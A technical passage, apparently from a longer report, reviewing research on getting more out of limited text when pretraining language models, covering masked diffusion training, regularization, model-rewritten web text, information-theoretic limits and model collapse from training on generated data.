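All the methods so far train models to predict the next token from the preceding ones. Given a passage of 2,048 tokens, such a model has to predict the same tokens from the same contexts in every epoch. Diffusion language models learn a different task, in which the predictions for a passage change from one epoch to the next. The most common kind, masked diffusion, trains as follows.

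1. Choose a masking rate r at random between zero and one.
2. Replace each token with a mask symbol with probability r.
3. Predict the hidden tokens from all the visible ones, both before and after the gap.
4. Add up the surprise at the hidden tokens and divide by r, to make up for the smaller number of hidden tokens at low rates.

A masked diffusion model writes text by starting with a fully masked passage and filling it in gradually. During training, the sentence "she poured the tea into a cup" might have "tea" masked in one epoch and "poured" and "cup" masked in the next. The model has to predict the same word from different clues, so memorising which word follows a particular opening helps less. A passage of 2,048 tokens can be masked in 2^2048 ways, so the model almost never sees the same masked version twice.

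Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, compared this task with next-token prediction. They trained 100 models of each kind on 25, 50 or 100 million tokens, for up to 800 epochs. At the optimal compute for a single pass over 100 million tokens, diffusion did far worse, with a loss of 10.65 against 7.07. Diffusion overtook next-token prediction when trained for many epochs. The best next-token loss was 3.71, after 50 epochs, while diffusion reached 3.55 after 500 and was still falling. The best diffusion model trained on 500 million tokens outscored the best next-token model on seven of nine language tests.

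In the effective-data law of Muennighoff and colleagues, a larger value of the constant R* means that repeated text loses value more slowly. Prabhudesai and colleagues estimated R* at about 31 for ordinary models and about 500 for diffusion models. In their fitted curves, repeated text was nearly as good as fresh text for up to 100 epochs of diffusion training. But the baseline here is the value of fresh text to a diffusion model, which learns less from a single pass than an ordinary model does. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, found that for a given compute budget, single-pass diffusion training works best with two to five times as much text as ordinary training.

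Their study also shows that diffusion models do eventually overfit. Across more than 20,000 runs, the loss first fell and later rose as the number of epochs increased. The turning point came at roughly

260·U^0.39/N^0.55

epochs, with U and N in billions, so it came later with more unique text and sooner with larger models. The formula predicts that a model with one billion parameters could train for 260 epochs on a billion tokens before its loss rose, and that one with 10 billion parameters could train for about 1,100 epochs on a trillion. These numbers show how long training can continue without harm, but the last few hundred epochs may add very little.

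Ni and colleagues warn that the formula tends to overestimate the best number of epochs and underestimate the best model size. The formula's fitted floor was also negligible, while their fit to single-pass runs gave a floor of 2.41.

Even where diffusion wins, it needs a great deal of compute. In the fit by Prabhudesai and colleagues, the compute at which diffusion matches ordinary training on the same corpus grew as U^2.17, where U is the number of unique tokens. Ten times as much text raises this crossover about 150-fold. For 100 million tokens, the crossover is about 5×10^19 operations, roughly 16,000 times the compute needed for a single pass with a model sized at 20 tokens per parameter.

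The constants from the two studies are inconsistent. For 100 million tokens, the formula from Ni's scaling study puts the lowest diffusion loss at about 2×10^19 operations, which is less compute than the crossover in the study by Prabhudesai and colleagues. Combining the constants would therefore imply that diffusion has no advantage at a corpus size where that study measured one.

In the largest comparison, *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025), Ni, Liu and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter diffusion model on 10 billion unique tokens of Python code for 150 epochs, or about 1.5 trillion tokens in total. It overtook an ordinary model trained with matched settings. The crossover came later with more or better text and earlier with larger models. They attribute the diffusion model's advantage to its varied order of prediction, extra computation per token and changing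 masks. They report that adding noise to ordinary training helped but did not close the gap.

### Giving ordinary models the same advantages

Using the same settings for both methods can still favor one of them. Prabhudesai and colleagues kept weight decay at 0.1 throughout, the value at which Kim's team found that ordinary models overfit. The diffusion models may have won because randomly masking tokens supplied the regularization that the ordinary models lacked. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes most of diffusion's data efficiency to this masking. It also reports that ordinary models do as well or better with weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

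Prabhudesai and colleagues had tested part of this idea. They found that hiding some of an ordinary model's input tokens, or randomly dropping connections between tokens, did not lower its loss, but that training it to predict the tokens of each passage in several different orders lowered it. With 16 orders, its loss after 100 epochs came close to that of a diffusion model. They concluded that the variety of orders explains much of diffusion's advantage. If so, an ordinary network could get most of the benefit from a change in how its training text is presented.

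Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried a wider range of changes in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*. They trained a model with 150 million parameters on 75 million tokens and always tested it on ordinary next-token prediction. Without changes, its loss reached a minimum of 4.015 after 16 epochs. Masking 15 percent of the input tokens lowered the minimum to 3.910, and replacing 15 percent with random tokens lowered it to 3.841. Chen's team thinks replacement worked better because a mask shows the model where information is missing, while with a random token the model has to work out from the context what is wrong.

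Reading half of the passages backwards gave 3.910. Sometimes training the model to predict a token two to five places ahead, instead of the next one, gave 3.870. The best result, 3.805 after 68 epochs, came from combining both changes with random replacement of 5 percent of tokens. But the gains from separate changes do not always add up. Replacing 15 percent of tokens while predicting later ones gave 3.995, hardly better than no change, probably because the random tokens corrupted the context needed for the harder predictions.

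These results support the objection only indirectly. Chen and colleagues did not train a diffusion model for comparison. They also used a weight decay of 0.033, a third of the customary value and far below what Kim's team found best, so their changes may partly have made up for weak regularization.

Xu and colleagues made the missing comparison. They trained both kinds of model on 100 million tokens of web text, with a weight decay of 0.1 and with a much stronger one, between 0.8 and 1.6 depending on model size. They also tried supplementing ordinary training with a second task, predicting the next token from a passage with up to half of its tokens masked. The table shows the losses.

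| Training method | 140 million parameters | 257 million | 664 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, weight decay 0.1 | 3.95 | 3.88 | 3.82 |
| Diffusion, weight decay 0.1 | 3.65 | 3.60 | 3.68 |
| Ordinary, strong weight decay | 3.47 | 3.42 | 3.37 |
| Diffusion, strong weight decay | 3.58 | 3.48 | 3.39 |
| Ordinary, strong weight decay and masked exercise | 3.47 | 3.40 | 3.33 |

At a weight decay of 0.1, diffusion models have a loss 0.14 to 0.30 nats lower than ordinary models. With strong weight decay both methods improve, and the ordinary models have slightly lower reported losses. That comparison somewhat favors them, because a diffusion model's reported loss is an upper bound on its true loss, and because Xu and colleagues tuned the strong setting for ordinary models and reused it for diffusion. The two methods are best treated as roughly equal at these sizes, and the gap in reported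 losses shrinks as the models grow. The objection therefore holds for the small web corpora that provide most of the evidence for diffusion.

Masking still helps a little when added to strong weight decay. Averaged over five random seeds, it lowered the loss by about 0.006 nats for a 72-million-parameter model and by 0.03 nats for a 1.4-billion-parameter model. Xu and colleagues estimate that, with 200 to 400 million tokens, this is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique text. At 140 million parameters, the tuned method with strong weight decay had lowered the loss by 0.47 nats, more than twice the 0.21 that Chen's team gained from its best combination. Adding masking lowered it by only another 0.003. Weight decay probably provides much of the same benefit that augmentation gives a weakly regularized model. None of these studies tested backward reading or random replacement on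 top of strong weight decay, so those changes might add more.

Masking also changed some individual predictions substantially, although the average gain was small. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, masking lowered the surprise by at least one nat at 6.6 percent of the test tokens and raised it by at least one nat at 5.4 percent. The largest improvements often came at common words and punctuation marks after unusual text, such as rare names or a mixture of scripts. Two models trained on the same corpus can therefore have nearly equal losses while their predictions differ by at least one nat at about one token in eight.

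The Python experiment remains the best evidence that diffusion has an advantage of its own. It used 100 times as much unique text as the comparison by Xu and colleagues, but nobody has repeated it with strong weight decay for both methods. Nobody has yet compared diffusion with an ensemble of well-regularized models either, which had the lowest estimated plateau in the experiments by Kim and colleagues.

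### What "unlimited" compute would mean for the web

These methods need a feasible amount of compute for small corpora. The five-member ensemble that Kim's team trained on 200 million tokens took about 1.3×10^20 operations, assuming 16 epochs per member as their tuning rule suggests. This is about 11,000 times the compute of a single pass at 20 tokens per parameter. With the same proportions, an ensemble trained on the 100 trillion tokens of the filtered web would take about 3×10^31 operations. The diffusion crossover, extrapolated to the same corpus, is at about 5×10^32 operations.

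Villalobos and colleagues calculate that a run of 5×10^28 operations would use about 400 trillion tokens if text were plentiful. The ensemble would need nearly 700 times the compute of that run, and the diffusion crossover about 10,000 times. If compute continued to grow fourfold a year, the ensemble would become feasible about five years after such a run and the diffusion crossover about seven. Developers will therefore probably run short of new text several years before they can use their existing text as thoroughly as these small experiments used theirs.

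## Rewriting human documents with a language model

Ensembles and masked diffusion draw more from a fixed corpus by changing how a model learns. Developers can also use compute to change the text, by having one language model rephrase human documents and training another on the results. *Rephrasing the Web* (Maini, Seto and colleagues, 2024) introduced this method for pretraining. It works in four steps.

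1. Take a passage of human web text. The team used passages of up to 300 tokens, because longer ones often lost information in rewriting.
2. Ask a language model that follows instructions, the *rewriter*, to restate the passage in a chosen style. The team mainly used Mistral-7B and tried four styles: words a toddler would understand, Wikipedia-like prose, terse and difficult prose, and questions with answers.
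3. Mix the new versions with the originals, in equal amounts.
4. Train a new model on the mixture by ordinary next-token prediction.

The originals stay in the mixture because rewritten text lacks the stray symbols and odd formatting of real pages. Models trained on rewritten text alone had higher loss on many kinds of human text.

Maini and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 85 billion tokens of C4 plus rewritten versions of that text. It averaged 49.4 percent on eight tests of general understanding, compared with 47.3 percent for a model trained on twice as much C4 text without rewriting. Swapping in synonyms or deleting random words worked much less well. They concluded that rewriting cannot give a model new knowledge but helps it learn about three times as fast.

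Their loss results are weaker evidence about optimal prediction. Rewriting lowered the loss on the Pile, a collection of many kinds of text, but slightly raised it on new text from C4, the source of the corpus. A rewriter can make web pages more like the test text, which lowers the test loss even if the model learns nothing more about the original source.

### Which kind of text, and how much

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters to compare three kinds of synthetic text. One was web pages rewritten in Wikipedia-like prose, and another was web pages rewritten as questions and answers. The third was textbook-style chapters that a model wrote from keywords or outlines instead of rewriting a human document.

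Rewritten text alone was no better than web text. But when the training set was large, models trained on one-third rewritten text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. In a finer search, the best share of rewritten text settled at about 30 percent.

Textbook-style text did worse, and on its own it gave a notably higher loss than web text. Models trained on a mixture with one-third textbook-style text overtook those trained on web text alone after about 20 billion tokens, but models trained with two-thirds stayed behind. No human document constrains the content of a generated textbook chapter, so errors and gaps in the generating model's knowledge can affect it more than they affect a rewritten document.

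Kang and colleagues used unfiltered web text as their baseline, so filtering alone might have produced part of the large speed-up. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, found that rewriting helped less when the original web corpus was stronger.

Kang's team also measured loss on text from other sources: the Pile and Wikipedia articles. Every mixture of web and rewritten text had a lower fitted floor than web text alone. But the entropy of the test text doesn't depend on what a model trains on, so these floors must include something else, probably the mismatch between training and test text. Roberts and colleagues accordingly let the floor in their law vary with the share of rewritten text. The mismatch can't be mainly in vocabulary, because plain web text matched the test text most closely in single-token frequencies.

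Other studies found that a much higher share of rewritten text was best. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) puts the best share at 60 to 80 percent. The best share depends partly on the test. For models trained with 10^22 operations, Roberts and colleagues estimated that 32 percent was best for a broad range of text, but that rewritten text alone was best for mathematics and code. The best share also rises as human text becomes scarce relative to compute. When the same team trained 3-billion-parameter models on 5 billion tokens of human text, the best share was 13 percent with enough compute for three epochs and 71 percent with enough for 24.

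### Lower loss on the original web text

In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on rewritten documents lowers a model's loss on new text from the same source as the originals. As in their 2025 experiments, they used 200 million tokens of web text and assumed unlimited training compute. They had Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rewrite each of 164,000 documents in Wikipedia style up to 32 times.

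Without rewriting, the best 300-million-parameter model had a loss of 3.55. The loss fell steadily as the number of versions grew, and appeared to level off at 3.41 with 32 versions. By the team's data law, this improvement is equivalent to having 1.48 times as much human text. The baseline already used well-tuned weight decay and repetition, so this gain is in addition to theirs.

Simple rewriting shuffles all the versions among other documents, so the new model gets no indication of which ones share an original. Kim and colleagues tried two ways of making one long document from each original. The first, which joins all the versions and puts the original last, raised the data efficiency to 1.64. This order may help because the original is usually more detailed than its paraphrases, so predicting it from them is harder and teaches the model more than the reverse.

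The second method splits the original into equal pieces. At each break, the rewriter uses the text on both sides to write the background knowledge and reasoning that lead from one to the other. Inserting these passages into the document raised data efficiency to 1.80, with a loss of about 3.34.

Both methods allowed longer training before overfitting. With 32 versions, the best number of passes over the human text rose from 16 to 32, and the models could train for about five times as many steps. When the team trained with the settings that suited simple rewriting, the long documents still helped, but their advantage no longer grew with the number of versions.

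All these gains are modest compared with the remaining loss. If the entropy floor is 1.89, as in the team's data law, simple rewriting removes about 8 percent of the baseline's reducible loss, and inserting reasoning removes about 13 percent.

### A ceiling that falls with scale

Qin and colleagues fitted a general law for text derived from a human corpus, whether by repetition or by rewriting. For D tokens of human text and D′ derived tokens, the data term becomes B/(D + ηD′)^β, where η is the value of a derived token relative to a fresh one:

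η = (R*/r)(1 − e^(−r/R*)), with r = D′/D.

This has the same form as the effective-data law for repetition, with a ceiling of D(1 + R*). But R* is no longer a constant. It depends on model size N and on the number of human tokens per parameter:

R* = K·(D/N)^ρ·N^σ.

The fit used models of 14 to 600 million parameters and up to 16 rewritten versions of each document. The exponents ρ and σ are −1.52 and −1.30 for rewriting, compared with −0.42 and −0.41 for repetition, so the ceiling for rewriting falls much faster as models and corpora grow. The table shows the ceilings calculated from the fitted constants at 20 human tokens per parameter, as multiples of the human text.

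| Parameters | Human text (tokens) | Ceiling with rewriting | Ceiling with repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 600 million | 36 | 15 |
| 100 million | 2 billion | 8.4 | 9.3 |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 1.7 | 5.0 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 1.03 | 2.5 |

At 7 billion parameters, unlimited rewriting would therefore help only as much as adding 3 percent more human text. Qin and colleagues conclude from this that rewriting is ineffective at about that size and above.

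The result is an extrapolation to models 12 times larger than any in the fit, and it uses only one small rewriter, SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct. A stronger rewriter might have a higher ceiling. The models also trained for a single epoch on the mixture, so adding rewritten text reduced the share of human text. Kim and colleagues instead tuned the share of rewritten text and repeated the human text, which may have prevented some of the saturation.

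The constants also imply that more human text can make the best achievable result worse, which is impossible because a developer could leave the extra text out. For a model of fixed size, unlimited rewriting adds R*·D effective tokens, which shrinks in proportion to D^−0.52 as the corpus grows. With 30 million parameters, the ceiling is about 22 billion effective tokens for a corpus of 600 million tokens, but only about 16 billion for a corpus twice as large. The fitted decline must therefore be too steep for small corpora, and the prediction for 7 billion parameters extends the same decline.

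Although the conclusion is about large models, in the law the decline comes from the amount of human text. If D is fixed, R* rises slightly with model size, as N^0.22. That fits another result from Kim and colleagues, in which a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on the same 200 million tokens, gained at least 0.06 nats more from rewriting than the one with 300 million.

Roberts and colleagues dispute the extrapolation, citing a 22-billion-parameter model. When 32 percent of its training text was rewritten, the model had an average loss of 0.983 bits per byte on 16 kinds of text, compared with 1.061 when it was trained on human text alone. The rewriter was again SmolLM2-1.7B, so a small rewriter can help a much larger model.

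But human text was plentiful in this experiment, so it doesn't test how far rewriting can extend a fixed corpus. The gains were also concentrated in text that was poorly covered by the human corpus, a selection of educational web pages. A third of the average improvement came from program code, where the loss fell from 1.106 to 0.694. On ordinary English web pages from C4, the loss was 0.827 without rewriting and 0.828 with it. The rewriter had been trained on a large amount of code, so its rewrites could contain some of what it had learned.

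Yu and Xiong (2026) test scarcity more closely in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*. They trained models of 400 million to 2 billion parameters on small corpora, mostly with about two human tokens per parameter. They trained the rewriter with reinforcement learning, rewarding good prose, faithfulness to the source and text that the current model had not yet learned. Whenever pretraining levelled off, they updated the rewriter and generated new versions.

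Rewriting gave 3.4 to 8.6 times as much effective data as repetition. For the 2-billion-parameter model with 4 billion human tokens, it was equivalent to 74 billion fresh tokens, while the law of Qin and colleagues gives a ceiling of about 24 billion. However, Yu and Xiong calculated effective data from accuracy on nine tests instead of loss. Their two larger models also beat models trained on the same number of fresh human tokens. Better use of the corpus alone is unlikely to explain this, so the question-and-answer formats probably suited the tests, or the rewriting model added knowledge that wasn't in the corpus.

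### What the rewriter already knows

In most of these experiments, the rewriter had learned from far more human text than the new model. Llama 3.1 8B trained on about 15 trillion tokens, 75,000 times the 200 million in the corpus it rewrote. Its rewrites can add facts, correct mistakes or show which phrasings are common. The new model therefore learns indirectly from the larger corpus too, and could do better than the corpus-limited optimum for 200 million tokens. This helps anyone with a small corpus and a strong rewriter. But the experiments provide little evidence about rewriting the whole web, because no rewriter can have learned from a far larger stock of human text.

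Rewriters add material that is not in the original documents. When Yu and Xiong asked an untrained rewriter to turn documents into questions and answers, 57 percent of the results had answers that were wrong or unsupported by the source. After training, 96 percent were faithful. A new model trained on the rewritten text closed 79 percent of the accuracy gap between repetition and fresh text with the full method, but only 39 percent without the faithfulness reward. At least in this setting, unsupported additions did more harm than good. A faithful rewriter could still pass on its general knowledge of how people write.

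Kim and colleagues argue that the gains are not just knowledge borrowed from the rewriter, because larger models gained more from the same rewriter. But the larger model in their test had also seen only 200 million human tokens and was still far weaker than the rewriter. A better argument is that making the rewriter bigger soon stops helping. Kang and colleagues got better results with an 8-billion-parameter rewriter than with a 3-billion one, but a 70-billion one was no better and sometimes worse. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* reports negligible gains above 1 billion parameters for most prompts. If borrowed facts were the main benefit, the largest rewriter should have helped most.

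The same paper also describes an experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rewrote articles for its own training. Training repeatedly on the original articles, which totaled 1.3 million tokens, raised its accuracy on questions about them by up to 3.5 percentage points, while training on its rewritten versions raised it by 16.6 points. No stronger model was involved, but Llama had already been trained on trillions of other tokens before the experiment.

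Rewriting lowered the estimated loss plateau of an ensemble by at least 0.12 nats from 3.31, while text from a model trained on the same corpus did not lower it. Rewriting therefore provides a gain beyond that of averaging models. This gain could come from better use of the corpus or from the outside knowledge that only the rewritten text contained.

### Rewriting without an outside teacher

Removing this ambiguity requires a rewriter that learns from the same corpus as the new model. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*. They first trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the corpus and found pairs of related documents in the corpus. They then trained the model to write the second document of a pair from the first, and used it to generate a large collection of new documents. Finally, they trained a new model of the same size on both the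 human and the generated text.

The generated documents are more than paraphrases. For example, the model wrote an essay about espresso machines from a review of coffee houses in San Diego. Ordinary training treats documents separately, so it may miss what related documents have in common. Learning to write one related document from another makes the model use those connections, and training on the generated text passes them on. The only outside help was a small model that judged which documents were related.

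Yang and colleagues compared the method with repeating the corpus and with training on much more human text, using the same number of training tokens in each case. The table shows the improvements over repetition, with perplexities on OpenWebText2, a separate web collection, converted to nats.

| | 10 billion human tokens, 200 billion processed | 50 billion human tokens, 1 trillion processed |
|---|---|---|
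| Accuracy gain, generated text | 2.32 points | 0.84 points |
| Accuracy gain, more human text | 5.54 points | 1.73 points |
| Fall in loss, generated text | 0.097 nats | 0.004 nats |
| Fall in loss, more human text | 0.196 nats | 0.027 nats |

The method achieved 42 percent of the possible accuracy gain at the smaller scale and 48 percent at the larger one, but its share of the possible fall in loss dropped from about half to a sixth. The gains at the larger scale are small enough that chance could have affected them, and they are little evidence that generated text keeps lowering the loss as the corpus grows. The baseline repeated its text 20 times with fixed training settings, and a better-tuned baseline might have come closer to the method's results.

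Roberts and colleagues ran a similar test with direct rewriting. They trained each rewriter on the same 5 billion tokens as the new model and gave both the same number of parameters. Because a model with so little training doesn't follow instructions, they also trained the rewriter on 7 million tokens of documents rewritten by a much stronger model, GLM-5.2. This text was only 0.14 percent of the size of the corpus, so the rewriter could have learned few facts from it.

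At every size from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, some mixture with rewritten text reached a lower loss than the best run on human text alone. This is the strongest evidence that rewriting helps a model use what its corpus already contains. The largest model had fewer than two human tokens per parameter, a level at which the law of Qin and colleagues also predicts a substantial gain. The test used many kinds of text instead of new pages from the original source, so it does not show how much better the models predicted that source. Rewriting, like any method that only processes the corpus, cannot lower the corpus-limited optimum.

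### Rewriting in large training runs

Roberts and colleagues describe rewritten text as a standard ingredient of modern pretraining corpora. Kim and colleagues list Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, the open model Olmo 3 and the web corpus Nemotron-CC among the releases that use synthetic versions of text. About half of the pretraining corpus for Arcee's largest model is synthetic, though some of that may not be rewritten documents. Microsoft AI instead used human text and code for its main training stage.

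The compute needed for rewriting depends mainly on the size of the rewriter. Roberts and colleagues count about four operations per rewriter parameter for each rewritten token, half for reading the original and half for writing the new version. Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter of the new model. A 1.7-billion-parameter rewriter therefore adds about 5 percent to the compute needed to train a 22-billion-parameter model on a rewritten token, while a rewriter as large as the new model adds two-thirds. Yu and Xiong's earlier *RePro* (2025) reports that rewriting low-quality pages with a 1-billion-parameter model worked better than using the same compute for more training on the best human pages.

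For a training run on the whole filtered web, even data efficiencies of 1.48 to 1.80 would barely lower the loss. Applied to 100 trillion tokens, they would reduce the data term by about 0.004 to 0.007 nats on the original fit of Hoffmann's law and 0.002 to 0.003 nats on the refit. Those efficiencies were also measured on a corpus 500,000 times smaller, using a rewriter trained on far more text than the corpus contained.

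## Training on model output: degradation and sources of new information

If a language model rewrites the whole web, its output and any model trained on that output both depend on the same human text. The strongest argument that such output cannot remove the limit set by a finite corpus rests on the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory.

### The data processing inequality

Suppose W is something unknown, X is data that depend on W, and Y is the result of processing X with no other access to W. Then

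I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; X).

I is the mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Processing can preserve or lose information about W but can't add any, whether the procedure is random or deterministic and however much compute it uses.

A coin has an unknown probability of heads, with every value from zero to one equally likely in advance. On average, ten tosses carry 0.85 nats of information about that probability. If seven come up heads, a simple model fitted to the tosses gives heads a probability of 70 percent. It can then generate a million more tosses, and a second model trained on those will also estimate 70 percent, with a standard error of only 0.05 percentage points. That standard error measures how precisely the second model recovers the first model's estimate, and the generated tosses add no information about the coin. A fair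 coin gives seven or more heads in ten tosses 17 percent of the time. If this coin is fair, both models have an excess loss of about 0.087 nats per toss, and only more tosses of the real coin would reveal the error.

For language models, W is the human source, X is the corpus and Y is the generated text. As *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) points out, the same bound applies if the extra material in a training procedure carries no information about the source beyond the corpus, so random seeds and filtering rules make no difference. A developer's assumptions about language can help, just as knowing that most coins are nearly fair would help, but a predictor can use those assumptions directly, without generating text. Text generated from a corpus therefore cannot lower the corpus-limited optimum.

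### Structure that limited computation misses

The inequality counts information as present in the data even when no feasible computation could extract it. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that this makes it a poor guide to what real models can learn. Their main example is AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, without training on human games. The rules of chess and the training algorithm both have short descriptions, so in the classical sense AlphaZero's games contain almost no information beyond them. Yet thousands of hours of computation produced megabytes of useful knowledge about openings, tactics and strategy.

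Finzi and colleagues define a measure that takes computation into account. For data X and a time limit T, consider every program P that can assign probabilities to the data within the limit. Let P* be the program that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and the second term is the expected number of bits needed to encode the data with its probabilities. The length of P* is the *epiplexity* of the data, the amount of structure that a learner with this much compute can extract. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to that learner.

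Finzi and colleagues tested the measure on cellular automata, which are rows of on-or-off cells. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. The researchers trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps from its starting state. Under rule 15, which produces a repeating pattern, the models soon predicted perfectly and had little to learn. They made no progress under rule 30, whose results they could not distinguish from random. Under rule 54, the loss fell slowly as compute grew, and the models learned a great deal of structure. Each rule takes eight bits to write down, and the starting row determines the final one. The differences therefore come entirely from what a model with limited compute can learn.

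Generated text can likewise lower the loss without violating the inequality. Ordinary training may miss a regularity when the clues to it are scattered across many documents. If a generator combines those clues and states the regularity explicitly, a new model can learn it more easily. This could explain why students improved on their teachers in self-distillation, and why rewriting helped even when the rewriter was trained almost entirely on the same corpus. Generated text can lower a data-limited plateau in this way, but a predictor with unlimited compute would gain nothing from it.

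Even unlimited compute extracts a limited amount of structure from a fixed corpus. If the loss follows the law of Hoffmann and colleagues, Finzi and colleagues estimate that the epiplexity of D tokens approaches

(β/(1 − β))·B·D^(1−β) nats.

For the 100 trillion tokens of the filtered web, this comes to about 300 gigabytes with the original constants and 160 with the refit. Ten times as much text would raise these figures four- to fivefold. Both are probably too high, because the formula measures the area between the loss curve and its final value, a method that usually gives results several times higher than the team's more rigorous one.

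More epiplexity does not always mean lower loss. Finzi's team also trained models on human chess games with the final position placed either before or after the moves. Putting the position first made the games harder to predict, but the models learned more structure and were later better at judging which side was ahead, though no better at chess puzzles. Epiplexity measures how much structure a model learns, and the researchers warn that this structure may be irrelevant to a given task.

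### Model collapse

Generated text can also make a model worse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) was the first prominent demonstration of what happens when each generation of models trains on the output of the one before. In the resulting *model collapse*, models first lose information about rare cases. Later, their output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety.

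Three kinds of error build up over the generations. Sampling error arises because every generated dataset is finite. Errors of expression arise when a model cannot represent the true distribution, for example when it fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks. Errors of learning come from the training procedure, which may not find the best fit even with unlimited data.

Sampling error alone is enough to cause collapse. Imagine a model that only counts words and copies their frequencies exactly.

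1. A word makes up one in a million words of the original text.
2. The model generates a million words. The chance that the rare word is missing is about 37 percent.
3. If it is missing, the next model gives it a probability of zero.
4. No later model can generate the word again, so the loss is permanent.

Other words disappear by chance in the same way, and eventually only one remains. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the number of generations before a word disappears is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original corpus. A word that appeared 100 times therefore lasts about ten times as long as one that appeared ten times. If rare patterns account for most of the data term, collapse first removes the kind of patterns that a larger corpus would supply.

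Neural networks rarely give any word a probability of exactly zero, so Shumailov and colleagues also tested a language model. They fine-tuned Meta's OPT-125m, which has 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia text, which lowered its perplexity on new text from 115 to 34. The model then generated a continuation of every passage in the training set, and the next generation trained on these continuations. After several generations without any original text, perplexity was clearly higher, though the models still learned part of the task. When every generation also trained on a random tenth of the original text, performance fell only slightly.

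Generating the text with beam search probably made the damage worse, because beam search looks for highly probable continuations and so favours common phrasing. The later models did produce more text to which the first model assigned high probability, along with some that the first model would never have produced.

### Keeping the human text

In that experiment each generation's text replaced the previous generation's, but on the web old pages remain alongside new ones. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared the two cases in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*. They trained models of 9 to 125 million parameters on the TinyStories collection and had each model generate a new collection of the same size. When the new stories replaced the old ones, loss rose with each generation. When they kept all the earlier text and added the new stories, loss stayed the same or fell.

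A linear regression shows why. Suppose there are T examples with d input features each, and the target is a linear function of the inputs plus random noise of variance σ². Fit a linear model to the examples, use it to generate new targets with fresh noise, fit again, and repeat. If each batch replaces the last, every round adds its noise in full, and the error after n rounds is

σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n.

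If the batches accumulate, the batch from round i makes up only 1/i of the data at that point. Its noise moves the fit 1/i as far, which adds 1/i² to the squared error. The total is

σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²).

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After 100 rounds, the error is 100 times that of the first model if data are replaced, but only 1.63 times if they accumulate. The original data matter as well as the amount of data, because if each round uses a larger but entirely synthetic dataset, the error still grows without limit, though only as the logarithm of n.

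This result contradicts the prediction of unlimited decline, but it gives no reason to expect progress beyond the original data, because the error never falls below that of the first model. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' language models did sometimes improve, perhaps because each trained for a single epoch, so a larger collection also meant more training updates. The original stories were also machine-written and may have contained fewer rare cases than human text.

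Part of the dispute is over the definition of model collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a survey that found eight definitions. Under the strictest, any increase in error compared with training on real data alone counts, so even the regression trained on accumulating data collapses. Gerstgrasser's team uses the term for error that keeps growing. This difference may help explain why *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data induces collapse but also lists accumulating real data as a remedy.

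### How much new human data is enough

The web also gains new human text every year, mixed with AI text that developers cannot always recognise. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) studies a simple version of this situation, in which a model estimates the mean and covariance of a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. In each round, the model receives a batch of real and generated samples, without labels showing which are real, and is refitted to all the samples received so far.

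Turgeman and Tirer prove that the estimates converge to the truth if and only if a certain sum over the rounds grows without limit. Each term is the number of new real samples in that round divided by the number of all samples collected so far. Any fixed share of real data in the new batches is enough, even 1 percent. If no new real data arrive, the squared error of the mean stays between one and two times its initial value.

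The share of real data has a large effect on speed, however. If α is the synthetic share of each batch and N is the total number of samples, the squared error of the mean shrinks as

1/N when α is below one half, and 1/N^(2(1−α)) when α is above it.

Halving the error then takes 32 times as much data when 90 percent of each batch is synthetic, and about 10^15 times as much at 99 percent. The harm would be slight at the two estimates of the AI-written share of new web pages, 35 and 52 percent. At 35 percent, halving the error takes twice as much data, which is the normal rate, and at 52 percent it takes 2.06 times as much.

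Those figures can't be applied directly to text, because a Gaussian has no long list of rare facts that could be lost. When Turgeman and Tirer repeatedly trained an image model, a high share of synthetic data also did more harm than the theorem predicts. Image quality eventually stopped improving, which they think may be due to their simple training method.

A steady supply of real data matters even more when each round of training discards the old data. *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025) shows for a family of simple statistical models that adding a single outside observation per round can prevent collapse, however many generated samples are used. But the model can still end up far from the truth. The paper's formula for the long-run result implies that m outside observations per round determine the parameters about as precisely as 2m real observations would, which is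 only two when m = 1. A prior or a penalty on extreme parameters can also prevent collapse in some of these models, but it does so by pulling them toward the developer's assumptions.

*Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) finds that, for models that choose among a fixed set of outcomes, training stays within a limited distance of a stable state once the ratio of human to synthetic data exceeds a threshold.

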